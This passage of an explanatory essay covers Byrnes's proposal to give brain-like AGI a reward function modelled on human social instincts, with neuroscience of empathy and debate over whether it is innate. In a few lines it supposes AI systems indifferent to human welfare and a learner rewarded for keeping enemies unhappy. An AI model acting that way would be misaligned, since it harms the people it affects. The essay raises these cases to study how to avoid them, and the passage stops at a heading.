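# Copying human social instincts, rather than a whole human mind, into a brain-like AI

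## What is the proposal, and what exactly would be copied?

A social-instinct AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, from making scientific discoveries to running a company. It would learn and make decisions by methods similar to the human brain's, and its designers would give it a version of the inborn drives that lead people to feel compassion, want approval and care about fairness. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Steven Byrnes has developed it furthest. The podcast notes to his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* describe him as a former physicist who is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation that funds work on neuroscience and AI.

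Nobody has managed to write down human values in a form that a programmer could use, but most people acquire tolerable values without such a description. This is presumably due partly to something in the brain. If researchers could find it and describe it as an algorithm, they might be able to reuse it in an AI.

### Rewards and learners

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, a piece of code called the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine to favour actions that lead to high scores. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one moment and γ is a number slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less.

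Someone who jumps into a cold lake learns that jumping in makes you wet and that being wet makes you cold. This knowledge becomes part of their picture of the world, and the unpleasant cold makes jumping less appealing. The next morning, they can foresee the cold and stay dry. Their dislike of being cold is innate, whereas they had to learn that the lake would cause it. Innate drives like this play the role in a person that the reward function plays in a machine. Engineers call a system that learns a picture of the world and plans with it "model-based", and Byrnes believes the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented on a computer.

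The learner and the reward function are separate parts, and a developer can change one while keeping the other. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, becomes very good at winning if its reward function rewards wins, and would become very good at losing if it rewarded defeats. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, adds that if the reward for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, is always zero, it will make random moves forever and will not develop a concern for justice. On this view, intelligence alone does not make a learner kind, so its builder must supply its goals.

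A reward function is different from a goal. The innate drives score experiences as they happen, and over years the learner develops wants from those scores. People travel across continents to attend weddings, for example, although no gene encodes a desire to do so. The proposal is to copy the drives and let the AI develop its own wants from them.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain along the same line. His "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and by his estimate makes up more than 90% of the brain. He believes these areas learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless at first, like those of an untrained neural network, and become useful only through experience. They still have some innate structure, because the genome has to specify the learning algorithm's architecture and update rules.

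The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep in the brain near the top of the spine. The genome specifies circuits there for particular jobs. One contracts the right muscles in the right order when a person vomits. Others make pain bad, and food good when a person is hungry, and send the resulting rewards to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks a foal can walk within an hour of birth because of reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem, not because evolution trained its cortex in advance.

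Byrnes distinguishes his two subsystems from the "lizard brain" of popular psychology. Lizards have both subsystems, and the amygdala, which popular accounts group with the hypothalamus, belongs to his learning subsystem. Both subsystems can also change with experience. A rat that has won many fights becomes more aggressive, and experimenters have traced this to lasting changes in a set of hypothalamic cells. Byrnes compares those cells to a counter that goes up by one with each victory, a much simpler kind of change than learning a language.

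Specialists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In an account he calls a caricature, Byrnes says that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea, and that George Ellis and Mark Solms came close to Byrnes's whole scheme in a 2017 book. He lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, some of what makes people sociable may sit in the cortex, and a copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it.

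### Three ways of getting human values into a machine

Whole brain emulation would copy the most. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, defines it as scanning a particular person's brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. The result would have that person's drives, and also their memories, language, loyalties and conscience, good or bad, but not their body. Nobody would need to understand how the conscience works, since a sufficiently accurate copy of a kind person ought to be kind too. But the copy would have to be detailed. Eth thinks that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than the cell, and he doubts that anyone will build an emulation without nanoscale probes to study that processing in living tissue.

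Copying only the innate drives means copying much less of the brain. Researchers would work out the circuits in the Steering Subsystem that underlie social instincts and write something similar into the reward function of a brain-like AI. Byrnes wants the circuitry that explains why people sometimes find an altruistic act attractive, not the dictionary concept of altruism, which people learn and which lives in the cortex. He doesn't expect such circuits to match the English words for emotions neatly. One candidate is his hypothetical compassion/spite circuit, which would make another person's pleasure rewarding if they count as a friend and unpleasant if they count as an enemy.

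An AI built this way would not have any particular person's memories or character, and it would start out knowing nothing. Byrnes calls slavishly copying human instincts a terrible idea, and names schadenfreude, rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power as instincts to remove or turn down if the circuits allow it. He thinks the AI would need both suitable innate instincts and suitable experience. In his view, upbringing alone isn't enough, since people have raised chimpanzees from birth in affectionate human homes and some of those cases ended in maimings.

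The third way is to train on human text, which is how companies make today's chatbots. A language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it picks up how people talk and reason, including how they talk about kindness. This training copies the output of human minds but leaves out the machinery that produced it, including the drives. Byrnes regards it as a strange process, with no parallel in biology, that turns an observation directly into a behaviour. A child, by contrast, imitates selectively. Pink sunglasses look desirable on the coolest pupil in the school but not on a pupil whom everyone dislikes. The child imitates out of a wish to be like someone, and Byrnes would say that this wish comes from an innate drive.

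He accepts that text training makes language models more or less willing to follow instructions in a common-sense way, but he denies that this will carry over to a brain-like AGI. He thinks imitation produces both the models' good behaviour and the limits on what they can work out for themselves. The contrast between language models and brain-like AGI may not stay so sharp, because developers now put their language models through a good deal of reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. These models therefore have reward functions too, though not ones modelled on human instincts.

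### From Bostrom's ranking to Byrnes's proposal

Eth reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), compared emulation with AGI that programmers design from the ground up and with "neuromorphic" AGI, which borrows key features of the brain's architecture without copying any one brain. He judged the neuromorphic route the most dangerous. Its design would be messier than one built from first principles, and so harder to align with whatever values its makers chose. An emulation might be messier still, but it would already have safeguards such as compassion, which a neuromorphic AGI would lack.

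Bostrom and Eth disagree about which of the other routes should come first. Bostrom seems to lean towards AGI designed from the ground up. He reasons that this kind will eventually be the most powerful, so humanity must survive its arrival in any case, and building emulations first only adds another dangerous transition. Eth would rather have emulations first. He argues that the brain tolerates small errors, that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies, and that fast-thinking emulations of able and decent people could then help design ground-up AGI safely. He concedes that work towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AGI by accident.

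Eth also illustrated the ranking with a graph that plots an AI's expected safety against its similarity to the human brain. As similarity grows, the AI becomes messier, which lowers safety in a straight line. Very close to a full copy, the AI also gains human values, and safety rises sharply. Together, the two effects produce a J-shaped curve with neuromorphic AGI in the dip. The graph illustrates an argument and contains no data.

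Byrnes's division of the brain implies that similarity to the brain need not be the single quantity that drawing assumes. One machine might have a learner much like the cortex and a reward function that rewards quarterly profit, while another might have the same learner with something like human compassion in its reward function. Eth's horizontal axis puts the two almost side by side, though they could behave very differently. Whether or not Byrnes had Bostrom in mind, his proposal answers the complaint about missing compassion by adding a drive towards it, but doesn't address the complaint about mess. Such a drive is only an ingredient of a compassionate character, so a social-instinct AGI would start with less of that character than an emulation of a good person would.

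In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues suggested reverse-engineering human social instincts, installing them in a machine and raising it in a loving human family. In 2021 Byrnes reviewed the methods he could think of for controlling a brain-like AGI, and listed human-like social instincts as a possible path to success in its own right. He was hopeful, but worried that researchers might have no way to test a reconstructed instinct until they had an AGI to try it on, and that the instincts might not work without a human body and a human community.

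A year later, Byrnes named the idea "social-instinct AGI" and contrasted it with "controlled AGI". The makers of a controlled AGI decide what it should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use every available tool to make it want that. The makers of a social-instinct AGI don't know in detail what it will want. If they trust it, it is because they understand the process that formed its desires and because a similar process sometimes produces good people. Byrnes recommends research on both approaches, since a project could combine them and nobody knows whether either is feasible. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because altruistic humans exist, whereas nature offers no example of a controlled AGI.

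### The learner that nobody has yet

The proposal assumes that someone has built, or nearly built, a learner that works like the brain's. Its source code has what Byrnes calls a reward function slot, where the programmers can put anything they like, and they have to decide what to put there. He expects most of the easy answers to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says that nobody yet knows a good one.

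Nobody is known to have such a learner either, although some prominent people now say that AGI has arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects statements to that effect from Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra (unrelated to Astera), and notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even if they are right, that wouldn't make the model brain-like. The term describes how a system learns and decides, and a machine could pass every test of general intelligence without doing either the way a brain does.

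Several well-funded groups, including Byrnes's own institute, Astera, are trying to close the gap. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao will lead a programme there on how the brain produces cognition and conscious experience, with more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). In February 2026, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, announced a companion programme to build AGI on the brain's principles, with more than $1 billion over the next decade (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Dileep George came from Google DeepMind to lead it. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, describes plans to fit mice with small brain-computer interfaces, record their neural activity as they navigate mazes, and turn the findings into code. George hoped to have 30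 researchers by the end of the year.

Flourish, a newer company, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from Jeff Bezos, Alphabet's venture arm and others, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). Its founders are looking for the brain's "core algorithm", a phrase from Wired quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, and they want AI that learns continuously on a small fraction of today's computing power. The Forbes article also includes Yann LeCun's laboratory AMI, which has about $1 billion in seed funding, in the same broad movement. AMI works on world models, the part of a learner that predicts what will happen next.

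McCaleb argues that the brain-inspired route is safer because people have a better chance of understanding a machine that works more like a human brain. Bostrom's ranking suggests the opposite, at least for a machine that resembles the brain only in how it learns. Byrnes doubts that understanding would be enough, because a brain-like AGI would hold millions of unlabelled concepts and keep revising them, and a firm that inspected them all would lose to one that didn't.

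Astera's published plans concern the learning system. Its *Neuro-AI* page lists some of the problems its AI researchers work on: continual learning, planning, reasoning about what might have been, world models, and how an agent connects a rare reward with the actions that earned it. The page doesn't mention social drives, but the list is only a sample, and McCaleb has told Forbes that today's AI lacks motivation, among other things, so the subject may well come up inside the institute. However, in the problem of connecting rewards with actions, the rewards are already specified. Byrnes works on what the rewards should be. In a 2025 talk, he said that he had no good plan for brain-like AGI and hoped nobody would invent it before there was one.

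## How could a fixed circuit respond to another person's feelings?

A reward function modelled on compassion has to give a bad score when a friend is sad, so it has to detect the sadness. Pain is simpler, because nerves carry signals of injury along routes that are much the same in everyone, and the genome can specify a circuit at the end of the route that makes those signals unpleasant. A friend's sadness doesn't arrive through a nerve, so people have to infer it from a flat voice on the phone or an unanswered message, using knowledge of the friend that took years to acquire.

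Byrnes places knowledge of another person's feelings in the Learning Subsystem, as unlabelled patterns of activity in the cortex, and the innate drives in the Steering Subsystem. The symbol grounding problem is how the Steering Subsystem's fixed circuits come to respond to the right patterns.

Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. Some set of cells in your cortex represents the insult, and its activity somehow triggers an innate dislike of being scorned. The genome can't wire those cells to that dislike in advance, because it contains nothing about Rita or politics. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its guesses as right or wrong, and the source of that signal still needs explaining.

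### Turner's argument

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to an AI developer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained AI will probably have some concept of a tree, but before training the developer can't know which parts of the network will encode it, or write a program that will find it there. The same is true of the genome and a concept such as death. Turner infers that no hard-wired circuit detects when a person is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner, or believes that someone outranks them. A hard-wired detector for cute faces is possible because signals from the retina arrive at predictable places.

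Turner argues that people's concern for each other does not come from a circuit that checks a fixed location in the cortex for the concept of a person. Such a circuit would need the concept to form in roughly the same place in every brain, but the cortex of people blind from birth develops a very different layout. The circuit would miss the concept in their brains, so they should lack whatever concern for others it produces.

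During 2022, Turner's estimate of the chance that he was wrong, and that the genome does have access to several interesting mental events, varied between 3% and 8%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that seems able to steer what a network learns into a chosen region. He thought the genome might do something similar in the cortex.

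Some of Turner's readers thought his early figures were too low. One argued that evolution had built elaborate machinery for regulating the body long before the cortex appeared, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting that machinery's signals. In this reader's view, the thought of a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon is already linked to an old bodily fear response because it sets that response off. Another suggested that the genome could identify a concept by storing examples, such as the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, and later finding the cell that responds to them most. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older machinery, but asked for evidence that it gives access to abstract concepts. He thought storing examples would probably fail in practice, as many plausible-sounding ideas in AI safety do.

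Byrnes's argument leaves room for indirect methods, and he uses goslings to show how one might work. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the midbrain fires at the sight of anything roughly mother-like. Its signal trains a group of learning cells to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends, the training stops permanently. The cells now respond to one particular object, whether a goose, a boot or a cardboard box. Their output runs along a fixed connection to the brainstem, where other circuits can reward the gosling for staying close to it.

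Byrnes offers the imprinting example as an exercise, not as a finding about geese. In it, the genome supplies a detector, a learner and the connection between them, but doesn't have to specify where the learner will represent the concept of a mother. When a reader raised imprinting, Turner pointed out that it starts from something the gosling can see. A friend's sadness, however, may not be visible at all.

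### Detectors and predictors

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, tries to explain how a fixed circuit could get from sights and sounds to feelings using four components: innate detectors, predictors that generalise from them, control over attention and learning, and a momentary readout of what another person seems to feel.

The detectors are simple checks that the brainstem runs on incoming sights, sounds and smells. One responds to blobs that scuttle like a spider, so a centipede may set it off and a motionless spider may not. Others respond to conspecifics (members of the same species). In people, the triggers would include a face, a voice, a human gait and a direct gaze. Byrnes is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind when they mate, fight, huddle or raise young. *Neonatal Transitions in Social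 Behavior and Their Implications for Autism*, a review by Shultz, Klin and Jones, reports that newborns turn towards their caregivers by something like a reflex. *Following Gaze* (Shepherd, 2010) reports that people react to the direction of someone's gaze within a fraction of a second. Byrnes proposes that all the conspecific detectors switch on a single signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. If he had to guess, he would place it in one of the small clusters of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus.

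A face detector can't explain why people react to the thought of a friend on another continent. For that Byrnes needs short-term predictors, small groups of cells, mostly in the amygdala and nearby areas, that each learn to anticipate one innate reaction. A predictor receives activity from the cortex and puts out a guess at how strong the reaction is about to be. When the reaction arrives, the predictor's connections change so as to shrink the error. In a simple textbook version:

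change in connection = learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × input activity

Suppose the predictor outputs 0.2 when a child sees a spider, but the child gets a jittery feeling of strength 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an input activity of 1, the connection from the child's concept of a spider to the predictor grows by 0.08. After enough encounters with spiders, the concept alone produces a strong output, and so may the word "spider" or the thought of cobwebs in the cellar. The brainstem can then act on the predictor's output as though the detector had fired, which is why people flinch when told a spider is behind them.

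*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why the predictor's output also has to count towards the reward. If only visible spiders produced a bad score, shutting your eyes would end it, and you would soon learn not to mind spiders you couldn't see. With the predictor feeding into the reward, believing that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant even with your eyes shut. Similarly, the conspecific flag can come on when you merely think of a friend, and you can enjoy a compliment an hour late, when you realise that a puzzling remark was meant as one.

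### Control over attention and learning

A predictor that learned all the time would learn many false associations. If someone were daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider ran across the floor, an immediate update would link the fright to the singer. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the predictor updates. The head and eyes turn, and the daydream breaks off. Visual areas of the cortex, which had been free to picture anything, now have to represent what the eyes see, and the predictor learns from those patterns.

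He also supposes that such a predictor's learning rate is zero or close to it while a person is imagining or remembering things. The predictor still responds to a daydream but learns little or nothing from it. The Steering Subsystem can therefore shape what a predictor learns without being able to read the patterns in the cortex. It does this by influencing what the person attends to and controlling when the predictor learns.

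Byrnes suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine is involved in both kinds of control, but says he doesn't know the details. The rest of his hypothesis depends on shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second. These are hard to notice even when one is looking for them, so introspection is a poor way to check the idea.

### Reading another person's feelings

Interoception is the sense of the body's own condition, such as its temperature, tension or pain. The cortex learns unlabelled patterns for these feelings, as it does for everything else. Byrnes proposes that certain predictors learn to turn these patterns back into signals that the Steering Subsystem can use, and that they learn only while people are attending to their own bodies. The associations they learn are almost trivial, for instance that the body is stressed when the cortex contains the pattern for feeling stressed.

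Suppose you notice your boss, Zoe. The conspecific flag comes on and briefly draws your attention away from your own body. The patterns for bodily feelings no longer have to match your own heartbeat and muscles, so they settle into whatever fits the other activity in your cortex, which is mostly about Zoe at that moment. If she looks harassed, the pattern for stress becomes active and the predictor sends its usual stress signal. The Steering Subsystem can treat this signal as information about somebody else because the flag is on. Learning is off, so nothing corrects the predictor for signalling stress when your own body was calm.

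Zoe may also be a tyrant whose visits are stressful for you. A separate predictor, which takes what you see as input and learns while you are looking at it, will predict that stress. The Steering Subsystem thus receives one signal for how the meeting is likely to feel to you and another for how Zoe seems to feel.

Byrnes calls the momentary readout a "transient empathetic simulation", but warns that even this name may overstate what is only a learned association between Zoe and stress. Ordinary empathy is slower, often takes effort and leaves people sharing the other person's mood. The readout doesn't necessarily lead to kindness, since people can enjoy a rival's misery. It also applies only to feelings. The Steering Subsystem has signals for arousal, temperature and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so the readout can't capture your thought that Zoe is looking at one. If Byrnes is right,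 no social instinct responds directly to what another person sees or thinks.

Others believe empathy needs much less machinery. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that the brain has to learn which of its many unlabelled patterns predict reward, and that it generalises what it learns about its own rewards to other people's. Evolution then limits this empathy, for instance by excluding rivals. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that humans built their models of themselves from circuits that had evolved to model other apes, so they empathise by default with anyone who seems similar.

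If spillover makes your brain predict a reward when you watch someone eat chocolate, and you get no chocolate, a brain that corrects its errors should stop making that prediction. Byrnes also argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that "I am happy" and "she is happy" aren't very similar situations, and that brains routinely attach different feelings to situations with more in common than these do. One response to him, *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, accepts that the spillover would soon fade but argues that a little extra circuitry could preserve it. In the discussion under the essay on learnt reward models, a defender of that view proposes circuitry that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a real reward or punishment. That is close to Byrnes's own circuit. The two camps mostly disagree about whether the signal lasts long enough on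 its own for evolution to use it, or whether learning also has to pause.

Byrnes believes in the readout partly from introspection, since he feels proudest of impressing a friend at the exact moment when he pictures the friend being impressed, and partly because he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts. There is at least one other candidate. A reader of Turner's essay observed that people show their emotions through their faces, pupils, blinking and tone of voice. Innate detectors could respond directly to a smile or a sob, and predictors could generalise from there, with no need to divert attention from the body. Byrnes allows for something like this in rats, which might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. This mechanism would work less well for feelings with no distinctive expression. Both mechanisms might operate in humans.

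Anyone building a machine would need to know which account is right, because expression detectors could work in a machine with no feelings, while Byrnes's readout uses the system's own feelings to represent someone else's. He has noted that leaving a major emotion out of an AI might interfere with its readout of that emotion in people.

### The compassion/spite circuit

Byrnes combines these parts into the compassion/spite circuit. When the conspecific flag is on and a body-reading predictor indicates pleasure or displeasure, a gate passes on a signal that another person seems to be feeling good or bad. Another signal, ranging from enemy to friend, determines whether the first is rewarding or unpleasant.

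The strength of the response depends on arousal, which here means the brief jolt of alertness when you notice someone. Byrnes treats this jolt as a measure of how much is at stake. You may feel equally warm towards your neighbour and your boss but still react far more strongly to your boss's frown.

An illustrative formula, which is simpler than Byrnes's hypothesis and not his own, shows how the signals combine once the gate is open:

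reward = friend value × arousal × inferred pleasure

In this example, the reward is the product of friend value and inferred pleasure, which each run from −1 to 1, and arousal, which runs from 0 to 1. If a good friend (0.8) seems unhappy (−0.6) and arousal is moderate (0.5), the reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.24, so the encounter is unpleasant. If the friend cheers up to +0.6, the reward rises to +0.24, and a reinforcement learner will come to favour whatever caused the change. If an enemy (−0.8) is as unhappy as the friend was, the reward is also +0.24. This is schadenfreude, and it gives the learner a reason to keep the enemy unhappy. If arousal drops to 0.1, the unhappy friend produces a reward of only −0.048, which is close to indifference.

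Byrnes's own view is more complicated. He suspects that friend and enemy are represented by two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness are in the hypothalamus. If so, crossing zero between friend and enemy may change more than the sign. He also thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which people describe as being overwhelmed.

The friend value is still largely unexplained, which is a large gap because it determines whether the circuit produces kindness or cruelty. Byrnes suggests that a person's value drifts towards "friend" when good things happen around them, even for non-social reasons, such as when they bring food to someone who is hungry. He expects that many other innate circuits push the value up or down, but leaves them for later.

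### One circuit, four kinds of reward

Compassion is a wish for Ahmed to feel good, while the wish to be liked is a wish for him to feel good about you. The second wish seems to require extra machinery in the brain to register what his feeling is about, but Byrnes thinks timing makes that machinery unnecessary.

When Ahmed turns and looks you in the eye, your gaze detector fires, the conspecific flag comes on and your arousal jumps, so the circuit responds at its strongest. Ahmed is very probably thinking about you then, and any pleasure he seems to feel is likely to be pleasure at seeing you. Much the same happens when he turns to face you in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". Over many such encounters, you come to want him to be pleased with you, not just pleased. The circuit can't distinguish pleasure at seeing you from other pleasure, so a stranger who catches your eye while smiling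 at a private joke should also make you feel slightly better, even though the smile has nothing to do with you.

Byrnes argues that although compassion and the wish for approval share a circuit, the kindest people need not crave approval the most, because people differ in what sets the circuit off. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact. Her circuit fires mainly when others are thinking about her, so she has a strong wish to be liked and less compassion. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may respond readily to someone at the edge of their vision but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. He also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal he takes to be low, will care more about status relative to compassion. He hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

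Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake, as long as the other person isn't an enemy. This would explain why people can care intensely about the opinion of a boss they only mildly like.

The circuit can produce four kinds of reward, which *Social drives 1* sorts by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

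| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like you, be impressed by you and give you credit |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could do so much, but he admits that evolution could equally well have produced two circuits, or seven. He thinks separate circuits underlie play, loneliness, love and a general wish to be around people. He has also sketched one for the wish to be feared, which produces a reward when another person shows signs of fear or submission. His first version would also fire when a bully made your friend submit while threatening you too, so he proposed switching it off whenever you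 feel afraid.

### Pride, norms and punishment

Because thoughts can produce reward, imagined approval can be rewarding too. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can put on a pair, picture their reaction and immediately get a faint version of the reward you'd get from their real approval. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride. He guesses that some people might turn their attention to how they look to others ten thousand times a day.

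Byrnes thinks norm-following has the same source. People want to live in ways that their friends and idols would approve of, so they pick up norms from those people rather than from everyone. A 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and may deliberately ignore 40-year-olds. The circuit doesn't specify the norms, which could concern honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding. People still feel some pull to follow a norm when nobody will find out if they break it. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where you can be sure that it won't escape and still feel uneasy. He expects the pull to be weak in such cases, and people do break rules when they think they can get away with it.

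Norms also depend on people punishing violators, and Byrnes first explained this punishment by approval too. If your friends admire honesty, criticising a liar in front of them makes them associate you with honesty. A reader objected that this works only if people already take punishment as a sign of what the punisher values. Someone who had never seen a liar punished would have no reason to expect approval for punishing one. So Approval Reward could sustain punishment, but something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

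Byrnes responded with a two-step model. In the first step, conflict arises for reasons unrelated to approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one of them. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth more as an "enemy", and Alice becomes angry and wants to make her suffer. In the second step, everyone has seen this happen many times and has learned that people get angry at those whose actions they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can now get angry at someone who breaks a norm that Doris cares about. Doris will infer that Carol shares her values, and Carol enjoys the prospect of Doris's approval.

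The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could say more about how the friend value changes. Byrnes had conceded that he hadn't worked out that mechanism, which the first step depends on. According to the reply, the unpleasant half of the circuit also helps uphold norms, so a designer who removed spite from a machine might remove one of the original motives for punishing wrongdoing. Byrnes thinks, however, that sympathy for victims, combined with ordinary planning, would be enough to make the machine stand up to bullies.

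### Awkward cases and falling confidence

Some familiar emotions don't fit the table easily. A reader of *Social drives 1* asked about envy of a friend's success, admiration for a rival, compassion for a wounded enemy and guilt over something nobody will discover.

Byrnes answered that envy is the same frustration people feel when juice is missing from their usual lunch, not a social instinct. He thinks admiration and hostility towards one person can alternate within a second or two, depending on which side of the person comes to mind, but can't occur at the same instant. Compassion for an enemy involves a similar switch, perhaps helped by pride in being compassionate. Private guilt reflects a gut feeling that someone might find out after all.

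Each answer is reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis very flexible. If the friend value can flip within a second, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any mixture of kindness and hostility. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact and described much of his reply as early brainstorming. The reader also proposed experiments, including one to record activity in the brow and cheek muscles while people think about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes doubted that the experiments would settle anything, since he could explain either result. He puts more hope in tracing the circuits directly.

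In 2024 he called the two-subsystem background, the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid" in his own mind. He felt "pretty good" about two newer parts, the control of attention and learning and the readout of other people's feelings. He considered the compassion/spite circuit and the other specific instincts much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". The current version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a 26-page preprint that he still subtitles "a sketch".

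He is therefore least confident about the part that a social-instinct AGI would copy most directly. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy cells. If the evolutionary psychologists are right about the cortex, even the background is less secure than he thinks, because some of the functions he assigns to predictors and shifts of attention might be unnecessary.

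## Are compassion and fairness innate, or learned?

A developer who copies innate circuits gets only what evolution put into them. If concern for others is innate, the copy will include it. If children learn it from the people around them, the copied circuits supply at most some of the ingredients, and the developer also has to provide something like a childhood. Nearly every human trait depends on both genes and experience, so the developer needs to know which parts of compassion and fairness exist before any learning.

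The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" in *Innateness in Mind*, and treats any process that uses a set of rules to extract information from input as learning. An innate trait in this sense can still change. For example, bitter tastes are unpleasant from birth, but people can come to enjoy them.

### Heyes's case for learning

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, argues that people learn to feel what others feel. She defines empathy as a feeling that is caused by another person's feeling and matches it, so being saddened by someone's sadness counts, but being pleased by it doesn't. Her argument concerns the automatic process that produces the matching feeling, not the slower processes involved in interpreting it and deciding what to do. She thinks people learn from experience to connect the sight of a wince with pain instead of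 pleasure.

Heyes calls this hypothesis Learned Matching. A baby who cries in distress hears the crying while she feels the distress, and comes to associate the two. After that, someone else's crying can set off the feeling. A baby can't see her own face, so she has to learn to connect expressions with feelings in other ways. Parents often imitate their babies' expressions, so a baby sees a smile when she is happy. People also react to the same events together, as football fans do when their team disappoints them. According to studies that Heyes cites, Western babies spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver, the two match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79% of those cases the adult is imitating the baby.

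Newborns have had little time to learn, so they ought to be the best evidence against Heyes's view that compassion is learned. In the first three days of life, they cry more at the sound of another newborn's crying than at equally loud white noise, a synthetic cry or the cry of an infant chimpanzee. Heyes replies that they have already spent hours hearing themselves cry. They cry less at the cries of older babies, which sound less like their own, and in one experiment they cried most at recordings of themselves. We wouldn't expect these results if they were responding instinctively to other people's distress. In another experiment, other babies' cries had more effect than their own, but the babies had produced their own recorded cries only 30 seconds earlier, and Heyes thinks the other cries had more effect because they were new. She may be right, but an account that explains one result by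 familiarity and the next by novelty could fit almost any finding.

Psychologists also used to believe that newborns copy adults' facial gestures, which would require some inborn way to match the faces they see with what they feel in their own faces. Researchers then tested more than 100 babies on 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks old, and found no imitation.

The evidence that experience matters later is better. Rodents freeze when they watch another animal receive an electric shock, but only if they have felt a shock themselves. Children of depressed mothers get less mirroring and show less empathy, which fits the hypothesis, though these children also inherit their mothers' genes. In 1982 Englis and colleagues gave adults a pleasant experience whenever they saw another person in distress. After only 16 of these mismatched trials, the adults' faces and bodily reactions showed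 either indifference or what the experimenters described as envious and sadistic responses. Heyes has found no evidence that people learn matching feelings more readily than mismatched ones.

Even if Heyes is entirely right, there may still be much to copy. Feeling what someone feels is different from wanting them to feel better, and Heyes accepts that the automatic response can lead to harm as well as help. Byrnes also thinks that people learn to connect another person's expression with a feeling. But he considers the compassion/spite circuit, which would make a friend's distress unpleasant, to be innate, and Heyes's evidence has little bearing on that claim. Her hypothesis would, however, mean that a developer couldn't build in empathy ready-made. The machine would need experiences that connect people's expressions to its own feelings, and some experiences could teach it the wrong connections.

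### What babies and twins can show

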